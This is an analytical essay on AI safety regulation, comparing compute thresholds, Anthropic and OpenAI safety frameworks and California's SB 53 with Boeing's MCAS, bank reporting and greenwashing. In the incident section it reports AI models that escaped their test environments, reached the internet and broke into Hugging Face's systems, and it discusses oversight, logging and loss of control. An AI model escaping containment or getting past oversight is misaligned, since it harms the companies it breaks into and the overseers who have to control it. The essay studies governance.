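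Boeing made level B a design objective and a sales promise. The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation. In December 2011, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each plane if Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new versions interchangeably. It also agreed to cover the cost of any required training beyond ten hours. By 2019 Southwest had received, ordered or taken options on 395 of the planes, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million for Southwest alone. Boeing announced in July 2014 that pilots would not need a simulator course, although the FAA did not reach even a provisional decision until August 2016.

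The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward and higher up, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilot. In 2013 a group of employees met to discuss how to describe it. According to a summary of the meeting, emphasizing that MCAS was new might bring "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to call the software MCAS inside the company but present it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, which older 737s already had. A Boeing employee authorized to check the company's work on the FAA's behalf approved the plan.

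In 2015 the FAA's training specialists listed six systems on the 737 MAX, not including MCAS, that might require more than level B training. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's programme leaders approved a major redesign of MCAS. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The training specialists did not know about the redesign, and they eventually approved a computer course that took about two hours.

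Boeing also did not share the results of a 2012 simulator test in which one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to report the test.

In October 2018 and March 2019, two MAX planes crashed and killed all 346 people on board. In both cases, a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

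Boeing denies it hid MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly described MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, by name and as a "new" system. The committee accepts that MCAS was technically part of Speed Trim. But an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had received the information in fragments, spread across groups that were not in contact with each other. The panel thought staff with all the information would probably have examined the system more closely.

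A simulator requirement might not have prevented the crashes, because the training would have helped only if it included an MCAS failure. But Boeing's wish to avoid the requirement did harm in other ways, by influencing what the company told people who might have questioned the design and by discouraging improvements. The FAA's threshold depended on how much the new plane differed from the old one, so adding a safety feature could make simulator training necessary. Boeing left out a backup airspeed indicator partly for fear of this. In January 2020, with the plane grounded, Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

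### What a compute threshold counts

AI laws avoid some of these problems by starting with a number that leaves less room for interpretation. California and the European Union both use the amount of computing that went into training a model. A common rule of thumb for this amount is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Leading models in early 2025 seemed to be trained on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). With that much text, a model crosses the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations at about 110 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ at about 1.1 trillion.

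There is a good case for such thresholds. A developer can calculate before training whether a model will be covered, and a regulator can check the figure without judging how dangerous the model is. Training on this scale needs scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so few companies can do it, and those that do are hard to overlook. Caputo credits the approach with keeping regulation light and placing its burden on the companies best able to bear it. A university or start-up with a small model can tell without a lawyer that the heaviest duties don't apply. California's revenue test is even simpler to apply, since a company's accounts already show its revenue. Without a threshold of some kind, a state would have to examine every new model or trust every developer to say which ones mattered.

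The number of training operations is only a rough guide to capability. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model that uses a tenth of them takes about a tenth of the computing to train, so its developer can make it ten times larger before it reaches the threshold. Better training data and methods also produce more capability from the same number of operations.

A developer can also improve a model's answers after training by using more computing on each question. Suppose a model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is below California's threshold. If the developer has it attempt a hard problem 100 times and pick the best answer, it may solve problems that it could not reliably solve in one attempt. California's count stays the same, because it includes later training, such as teaching the model to reason, but not the computing used to answer questions.

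Caputo wrote when larger training runs seemed to be producing smaller gains, and expected many more companies to reach the frontier by other methods. Large training runs have continued to produce gains since then, so the thresholds have held up better than that forecast implied. But the count still misses the other methods, which developers now use alongside large training runs. European law partly addresses this by letting the Commission decide that a model below the threshold carries systemic risk, though Caputo doubts the Commission will have the staff to consider much besides the threshold.

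The largest developers have little reason to stay below these thresholds, because a more capable model is worth far more to them than a safety report costs. A company whose models or revenue are just below a threshold has more reason to stay there, but nobody has shown that any company has held back for this reason. The thresholds that the largest developers write for themselves are more important for them.

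### Declaring that a model lacks a dangerous capability

Developers decide for themselves whether a model has reached one of the danger levels in their safety frameworks. Anthropic said in its original framework that it would pause if it lacked the safeguards for such a model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the framework, later said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher reports the remark for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, and adds that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

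Karnofsky was explaining why Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so he had a reason to stress the promise's disadvantages. But he was also admitting that a company with a strong reputation for safety felt the pressure, which is consistent with the evidence from banks. A promise to pause makes it extremely expensive for a company to conclude that its model has a dangerous capability, much as a capital requirement makes it expensive for a bank to report a high estimate of risk.

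This pressure can influence results even when everyone is honest. Suppose a model has crossed a danger threshold, and any reasonable test has a 30 per cent chance of missing this. If a company runs five independent tests, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will miss it. Employees who want the model to pass may sincerely find the reassuring test the most convincing. A company can limit this effect by deciding in advance which test will count, or by letting an outsider decide.

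Companies do sometimes declare that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, OpenAI classified its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that label. The dispute was then about what the label required. OpenAI's framework appeared to call for safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and read it as requiring these safeguards only if the model could also work by itself over long periods. It did not think the model could, but said it had no robust way to measure this. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear.

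If OpenAI's reading is right, the duty depends on a capability that the company cannot yet measure well, and the company treats the capability as absent in the meantime. If the company instead had to apply the safeguards until a test showed that the model lacked the capability, it would have a reason to develop the test.

### Whether Deep Think was a new model

Duties can also depend on whether a product is new. In its safety framework, Google promises to run fresh evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on difficult problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

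When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said it had also tested the model further and found it safe to release. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, with a separate model card. Gallagher infers from this that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model, and that for seven days customers were using a frontier model that Google had not announced.

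The timing makes that plausible but does not prove it. The two scores are also not a fair comparison of the underlying models, because Deep Think uses more computing on each question. However, Google's promise refers to capabilities and performance, not to whether the underlying model has changed, so a rise of more than 50 percentage points would be a good reason for new evaluations even if Deep Think ran on the old model. Google says it did these evaluations, but outsiders had no results to examine.

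Deep Think raises the same difficulty as the compute threshold. A developer that defines a "model" as a particular set of trained parameters can make a system much more capable without counting it as a new model. Boeing's employees similarly presented MCAS as part of Speed Trim, which was technically defensible but gave little idea of what had changed for the pilots.

### An incident below the reporting threshold

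In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed this itself. Days later, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's incident categories require an injury, a death or a catastrophe. A company did not need to play down the break-in to avoid reporting it, because the legislature had set the threshold too high to cover it.

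On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major developer to propose changes to SB 53, a California law it had opposed before its passage. It asked the state to extend the law to models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger protections against models that get round a company's internal security.

OpenAI appears to be learning from an accident. It told the public about an embarrassing event that SB 53 did not require it to report, then asked for a law that would cover such events. The proposal addresses a real gap, since a model can do harm before its release. It would also cover near misses, because OpenAI's definition includes conduct that "could" get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information.

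Stigler offered a less generous reading in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies with a great deal at stake will organize and lobby, while millions of voters who each have a little at stake will not. One of his examples was a threshold, the weight limit that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with the railways, and the limits tended to be more generous where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

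Stigler would ask what OpenAI gains from the amendments. OpenAI is already rewriting its safety rules after the incident, so it will bear much of the cost of monitoring anyway, and a law would impose that cost on its rivals too. If monitoring costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 4 per cent for one that has just passed California's $500 million threshold. The company that proposes a definition also has the best chance of getting one that suits it. OpenAI's wording closely matches the incident that was already public. It would apparently not cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's research, or one that took over another company's computers without putting confidential information at risk.

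The theory fits the beginning of airline regulation, when a lawyer for the airlines' trade association drafted the law, better than the end, when Congress deregulated the industry over the objections of most large airlines. It also fits this case only loosely. Anthropic and Meta had similar escapes and would probably have improved their monitoring without a law, so OpenAI would gain little advantage over them. Small start-ups, the rivals an established company might most want to burden, would presumably remain exempt from most of the law.

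Both readings may be correct, since a company can learn from an accident and still prefer the remedy that burdens it least. OpenAI's position on broader amendments would be more informative than its motives for this one. A company that mainly wanted to prevent another escape should accept a definition that covers every kind of serious escape and let outsiders decide which events qualify, while one that mainly wanted to control the rules would defend its narrow wording. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has said that California should have kept his earlier, broader bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

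## Compliance on paper

A company above a threshold can still comply with a safety rule without changing much about its work. The American AI laws mostly require a developer to write a plan, publish it and follow it. A plan written mainly to prevent accidents would differ a good deal from one written mainly to avoid fines, but either could satisfy the law.

### Formal structures and daily work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt many of their departments, job titles and procedures because outsiders expect a well-run organization to have them. These structures bring funding and protection from criticism even if they don't improve the work. When a procedure would get in the way of the work, the organization keeps it on paper but doesn't follow it. Sociologists call this decoupling. A school can employ certified teachers, follow an official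 curriculum and record attendance while hardly anyone checks what pupils learn. This needn't involve fraud. Staff trust their colleagues to do their jobs, and close inspection might embarrass everyone.

Edelman (1992) applied this idea to law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by American employers but gave them little guidance on how to comply. Edelman surveyed 346 organizations to find out when they had set up equal-opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules. Edelman argued that employers respond to a law with visible signs of effort when the law is vague, stresses procedure over results and is weakly enforced.

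Companies can then influence what the law means. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) studied internal grievance procedures, which personnel managers had promoted as protection against lawsuits. Courts gradually accepted these procedures as evidence of fair treatment. Similarly, AI developers invented the safety framework, and California then made it compulsory through SB 53.

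But a visible compliance office can also improve results. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black employees in management. Making a particular manager or committee responsible for increasing it did more, and also made the training more effective.

Sincere compliance may not be enough either. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that an organization can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had openly recorded damage to the seals in its rockets, and each flight that returned safely made the next one easier to approve. Barkett and colleagues see the same pressures in AI companies. They chose their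 three historical cases because investigators had documented them unusually well, so the cases show how drift happens but not how often.

### Banks that report too much

American banks must report transactions they suspect involve crime to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. A bank may face a fine for missing one but risks very little by reporting an innocent customer, because the law protects it from lawsuits and forbids it to tell the customer about the report.

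*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) explains how a badly set fine can make banks' reports of suspicious transactions less useful. A bank knows more than the government about which transactions are suspicious, and its reports are useful because they pick out a few from a great many. If the fine for missing a case is too low, the bank won't bother to look. If the fine is too high, the bank protects itself by reporting transactions that it hardly suspects, and investigators can no longer tell which ones it seriously suspected.

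Suppose a bank handles a million transactions. It finds 100 highly suspicious, and half of those are money laundering. Another 10,000 are slightly odd, and 0.5 per cent of those are laundering. The rest look ordinary, and 0.001 per cent of those are. A report costs the bank $100, so it reports a transaction if the chance of laundering times the expected fine for missing it exceeds $100. The agency has time to investigate 100 reports and can't tell them apart.

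| Expected fine for a missed case | Transactions the bank reports | Number of reports | Laundering found in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | None | 0 | 0 |
| $10,000 | Highly suspicious | 100 | 50 |
| $100,000 | Highly suspicious and slightly odd | 10,100 | 1 |
| $20 million | All | 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a $900 fee would raise the cost of a report to $1,000. With a fine of $100,000, the bank would again report only the 100 highly suspicious transactions, because only those have more than a 1 per cent chance of involving laundering.

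FinCEN received about 81,000 reports in 1997 and 4.6 million in the year to September 2023, though part of the increase came from extending the reporting duty to other businesses, such as casinos and money transmitters. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, published a survey of 19 of them. Among those that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement.

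That figure understates the reports' value, because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank. Most reports may never lead to anything, but when Congress's auditors surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies in 2020, they estimated that 72 per cent of the staff who conducted investigations had used reports from banks and other businesses between 2015 and 2018. Real reports also contain names and descriptions that investigators can use to sort them.

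Lower fines also have a drawback. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges over its controls on money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion. It had a compliance programme, with written policies and a staff, but between January 2018 and April 2024 its automatic monitoring left out 92 per cent of its transactions by value. A bank can have the required paperwork whether it floods the government with reports or, like TD Bank, hardly looks for suspicious transactions.

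Fear of a fine leads a bank to report more because it can't decide what counts as suspicious under the law. An AI developer writes its own promises, so the same fear would probably lead it to promise less. Suppose a promise to hold back a risky model until outsiders have tested it would earn a developer $200,000 worth of goodwill, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the developer will break it and pay California's maximum fine of $1 million. The expected fine is $300,000, so the developer is better off not making the promise. A higher fine would lead developers to make fewer promises, though they would keep the ones they still made.

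The developer can instead make the promise in a voluntary document and still earn much of the goodwill, without risking a fine for breaking its legally required framework.

### When planning works

A duty to plan can nevertheless change what companies do. In the 1990s, 14 American states had laws that required factories to examine their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. Massachusetts required factories to write the plan but not to carry it out. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared factories in the 14 states with factories elsewhere. Releases of toxic chemicals fell by about 30 per cent more where the laws applied, and factories there were more likely to change their production to use fewer chemicals. The effect seems to have faded after about six years.

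The size of that effect is uncertain, because factories only had to report a chemical if they used more than a set amount. In a later paper, Bennear estimated that up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts might have come from factories that dropped below this threshold and stopped reporting. Even so, the planning laws appear to have done some good without requiring any particular measure.

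Those factories had two advantages over AI developers. Chemicals cost money, so a manager who looked for ways to use less of them could also save money. Federal law also already required factories to publish how many pounds of each chemical they released, so neighbours and regulators could see whether a plan had worked. An AI developer that plans well against a catastrophe may save no money that year, and it has no comparable figure to publish.

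In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) asked when companies keep promises to police themselves. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had joined a federal programme that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. These plants were more likely to keep their promises if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and less likely if they had joined under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record.

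The finding about monitoring matters most for AI because no American state regularly inspects frontier developers yet. The finding about poor records suggests that self-written plans will help least at the companies that most need to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could add to ordinary enforcement but not replace it.

### Anthropic's voluntary policy and its legal one

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under the law, but they may publish other safety policies too. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it argued that the law would formalize practices that it and other developers already followed, and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. In December, however, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements.

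Anthropic said that its new compliance framework would cover SB 53 and other regulations. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. The compliance framework addresses cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control over it. It sorts models' capabilities into tiers and explains Anthropic's approach to reducing risks, protecting model weights and responding to incidents.

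In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would ensure that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". About two months later, on 24 February 2026, it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which dropped the policy's best-known commitment, the promise to pause. Anthropic did this openly and gave its reasons. But SB 53 did not protect the commitment, because it was in the voluntary policy. Even if the commitment had been binding, the law would have protected it little, since a developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

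Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes this to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

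Some of Anthropic's own plans are specific. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the company promises to maintain or improve its protections, which include filters on dangerous requests. It will publish a risk report every three to six months on all its public models, and on internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It must also publish a "roadmap" of safety goals and grade itself against them, though it describes the goals as "not hard commitments".

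Anthropic's strictest plans apply to AI that could make two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in a single year. Once AI reaches that level, Anthropic will keep central logs of all critical development work, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, and have at least one independent outside expert review its risk reports. It also recommends that all developers make a strong case that even a top-tier state could not use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe, but it can't promise to meet that standard by itself.

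GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concluded in its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about these constraints was better than commitments the company wouldn't keep. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But a goal that the company grades itself gives employees and critics less to point to than a definite promise to pause.

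Gallagher's article for the Midas Project is harsher about the compliance framework, calling it "significantly thinner" than the Responsible Scaling Policy and saying that its tiers carry no binding safeguards. Independent evidence supports the first claim. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) had to choose one of the two documents to score in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and they chose version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was "more comprehensive". Anthropic's own summary refers only to a general approach to mitigations, which is consistent with the second claim but doesn't prove it.

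Both comparisons used the Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood before version 3.0. The two documents now differ less on pausing because the voluntary one has since become weaker.

Anthropic also has an ordinary reason to keep two documents. It uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as threats to human existence, whereas SB 53 sets a far lower threshold. It wants the voluntary policy to focus on the worst dangers and not expand to cover every legal duty. This explains why the documents cover different risks, but not why the one the state can enforce contains fewer firm commitments.

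### OpenAI's tiers without consequences

OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is now its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the European Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) says its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The new framework applies the relevant parts of that policy to specific regulations.

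The two documents share several definitions. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The new framework has three tiers. Its top tier for cyberattacks repeats the older definition of Critical almost word for word. The tier covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

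OpenAI left out the consequence of reaching a level. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at High needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it can be released, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. The tables in the new framework contain only descriptions and examples. In a separate passage, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and says it won't release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but it doesn't define acceptable. OpenAI qualifies its promises with "as appropriate" or a similar phrase at least six times in 20 pages.

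In other ways the binding document covers more. It includes harmful manipulation and loss of control as full categories, although OpenAI has not yet set tiers for manipulation and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It describes how the company protects model weights and handles incidents. OpenAI also promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning, which could help an investigator. So the Midas Project's criticism of Anthropic only half applies to OpenAI, whose binding document is broader than its voluntary one but specifies much less about what must happen when a model becomes dangerous.

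| Document | Legal status | Main commitments | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | Binding under SB 53 | Risk tiers, an approach to safeguards, protection of model weights, response to incidents | To meet SB 53 and other regulations |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) | Voluntary | Regular risk reports, public goals, some specific safeguards | To set out best practice, even where it differs from the law |
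| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Binding under SB 53 | Assessment of four risks, no release above an "acceptable" level of risk | To explain how OpenAI meets regulations |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Voluntary | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | To define OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks |

A voluntary policy may still have legal consequences. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to follow its voluntary policy could be violating the law. OpenAI also writes that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the state might argue that this makes parts of the older one enforceable, though no court has ruled on that.

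### Accusations under SB 53

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment in its Preparedness Framework because it judged that the model couldn't work alone for long periods. It based this view on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

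The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already outperformed all other models on tests of working autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous wording before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

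OpenAI's later framework makes its position in this dispute look worse. In it, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold as a precaution, because it couldn't rule that out. It did not do this with GPT-5.3-Codex, although it had no definitive test of the model's ability to work alone.

The new framework also has no rule linking a high cybersecurity rating to safeguards against misalignment. If OpenAI released the same model today, its critics would find it much harder to show a breach. That doesn't prove that OpenAI wrote the document to escape such complaints, because it also had to prepare for European enforcement, which began that August.

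The next accusation concerned the new framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a risk tier for any of them. OpenAI assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework instead. It again said it was confident that it had complied, and pointed to the findings in its system cards.

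OpenAI could defend leaving out the tiers by reading the framework literally. The company promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish "details" of its assessments, but not to publish the tiers. For cyberattacks, the omission hardly matters. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, and the definition of that rating matches the definition of the top tier, so anyone can work out which tier Astra belongs in.

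OpenAI's handling of loss of control is harder to defend. The Preparedness Framework has no overall rating for this risk, so outsiders can't work out the tier. OpenAI states in the new framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a summary, with results, of each catastrophic risk assessment it makes under its framework. So either OpenAI assessed the risk for these models and owed the public a summary, or it failed to follow its framework. OpenAI could answer that results elsewhere in its system cards amount to a summary, and a court might accept that, since the law doesn't prescribe a format.

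The break-in at Hugging Face in July raised a similar question about OpenAI's unreleased models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quoted experts, including Johnston, who thought the models had reached the Critical level. OpenAI did not directly say whether they had. If they had, the Preparedness Framework required safeguards even during development. The binding framework covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets round human oversight.

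SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, has faced a similar accusation to OpenAI. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* mentions a separate complaint by the Midas Project that SpaceXAI may have broken the Californian law by failing to publish required information.

California has acted against OpenAI over the escaped models, but not over the missing tiers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed the company on 29 September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026). The state sued in November, and *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

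Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the case as one of public nuisance and deceptive claims about safety. Public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers or disturbs a whole community, regardless of what a company promised in a framework. A developer that writes cautious promises reduces its risk under SB 53 but remains exposed to older laws if its models do harm. This exposure gives it a reason to care about actual safety, but only to the extent that it expects an accident to become public and a court to hold it responsible.

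### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more than most developers. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, examined the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write one. They scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored zero on a criterion if it didn't mention it and 100 per cent if it met the highest possible standard. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

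Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes decisions and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
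| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The low scores partly reflect demanding criteria, which come from industries with decades of experience and which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. More usefully, they found that most companies say they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, and promise to develop safeguards later instead of naming them now. No company scored above 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for outsiders trying to hold it to account.

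The scores measure what companies promise rather than what they do, so a careful company with a short document would score badly, and a careless one could score well if its document were well written. For example, xAI received credit for its commitments although it had promised to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so others can check them.

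These ratings predate Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's new framework. The July 2026 AI Safety Index is more recent, but it grades companies as a whole, and its grades can differ from these ratings. SaferAI's researchers rated Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments, while the index gives Google DeepMind the better grade.

### The case for leaving the content to companies

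Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, defends laws like SB 53 that let companies decide what their frameworks contain. In Gallagher's summary of the argument, the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so the people who build it should take the lead.

Anthropic's experience supports Ball. By early 2026 the company had dropped the central commitment of its 2023 framework. It now says it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous or which safeguards will then be enough. If California had copied the 2023 policy into law, every large developer might now have to follow a scheme that Anthropic itself has abandoned. A rule that required particular tests could also encourage developers to work on their scores, as utilities and xAI have done. Gallagher concedes that legislators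 shouldn't write the technical standards, but doesn't want the companies to write them either, and would prefer independent experts under government supervision, as in accounting.

The SaferAI results suggest that Ball's argument is strongest for risk analysis, where even the best existing practices reach only 39 per cent, so a legislator would have little proven practice to copy. In decision-making, by contrast, the best practices reach 75 per cent, yet the median score for naming a senior executive responsible for risk is zero, and seven of the 12 companies say nothing about internal audit. The law could require a named executive and an internal audit without predicting how AI will develop.

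Regulation could also require companies to state in their frameworks what they will do when a model reaches each tier, while still letting them choose the action. A developer could still choose something trivial, but that would be easy to see. New York may be the first state to try something like this, since its new office will be able to write further rules if developers' descriptions are vague.

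## Safety as a selling point

Frontier developers also talk about safety where no law requires it, in advertisements, job interviews, share offerings and speeches. This is safety marketing, the use of safety claims, true or false, to win customers, staff, investors or political support. The public can learn how careful a company is from such a claim only if a careless company would find it too expensive to make.

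### When a claim carries information

Michael Spence set out the reasoning in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be, but a degree can be a useful sign of productivity if productive people find degrees easier to earn. In Spence's model, this is true even if students learn nothing useful, because less productive applicants don't find the degree worth the effort.

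Suppose an AI developer gains $10 million if outsiders believe its models are safe, and a public statement that they are safe costs $1 million. A company that makes the statement and is believed gains $9 million, whether or not its models are safe. Safe and unsafe companies therefore both make it, and outsiders learn nothing about which are which. The companies may still keep making it, because any company that stayed silent alone would look suspicious.

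Suppose a company can also invite a tough inspection. The inspection costs the safe company 4, mostly in staff time, and the unsafe company 15, because it must first repair or conceal many faults. After these costs, the safe company would gain 6 and the unsafe one would lose 5, so only the safe company invites the inspectors.

This separation depends on how much being believed is worth. If that value rises to 20, the unsafe company gains 5 by going through the inspection too. This is good if the company spends the 15 on repairs, but bad if it spends the money on concealment. So as AI companies become more valuable, inspections have to become harder to cheat to remain informative.

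### Greenwashing and silence

A company can also mislead people without saying anything false. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwashing as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad. One of their examples is a cruise line that advertised its advanced wastewater treatment but had installed it on only 3 of its 26 ships. Another comes from a US federal programme that let electricity companies choose which projects to report. Participants reported that their greenhouse gas emissions had fallen between 1995 and 2003, but their total emissions had risen, while companies outside the programme had cut theirs.

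Their model shows why punishing this behaviour can make some companies say less. A company has two activities, each of which may succeed or fail, and it doesn't always learn the result. It can publish or withhold what it knows, but it can't lie. An activist punishes companies that publish a success and hide a failure.

The table applies the model to two invented companies. Each has two activities and knows that one went well and the other badly. Outsiders value an activity at 1 if they know it went well, 0 if they know it went badly, and otherwise at the probability that it went well. The careful company's activities go well 80 per cent of the time, but it learns half of its results. The careless company's activities go well 40 per cent of the time, and it learns 90 per cent of its results.

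| What the company publishes | Value to the careful company | Value to the careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Only the success, with no penalty | 1.67 | 1.06 |
| Only the success, with an expected penalty of 0.6 | 1.07 | 0.46 |
| Both results | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nothing | 1.33 | 0.13 |

Without a penalty, both companies publish only the success. With the penalty, the careless company publishes both results, while the careful one publishes nothing. Outsiders give the careful company the benefit of the doubt, since it usually succeeds and may simply not know its results. (They revise what they infer once companies change their behaviour, but not by enough to alter either choice.)

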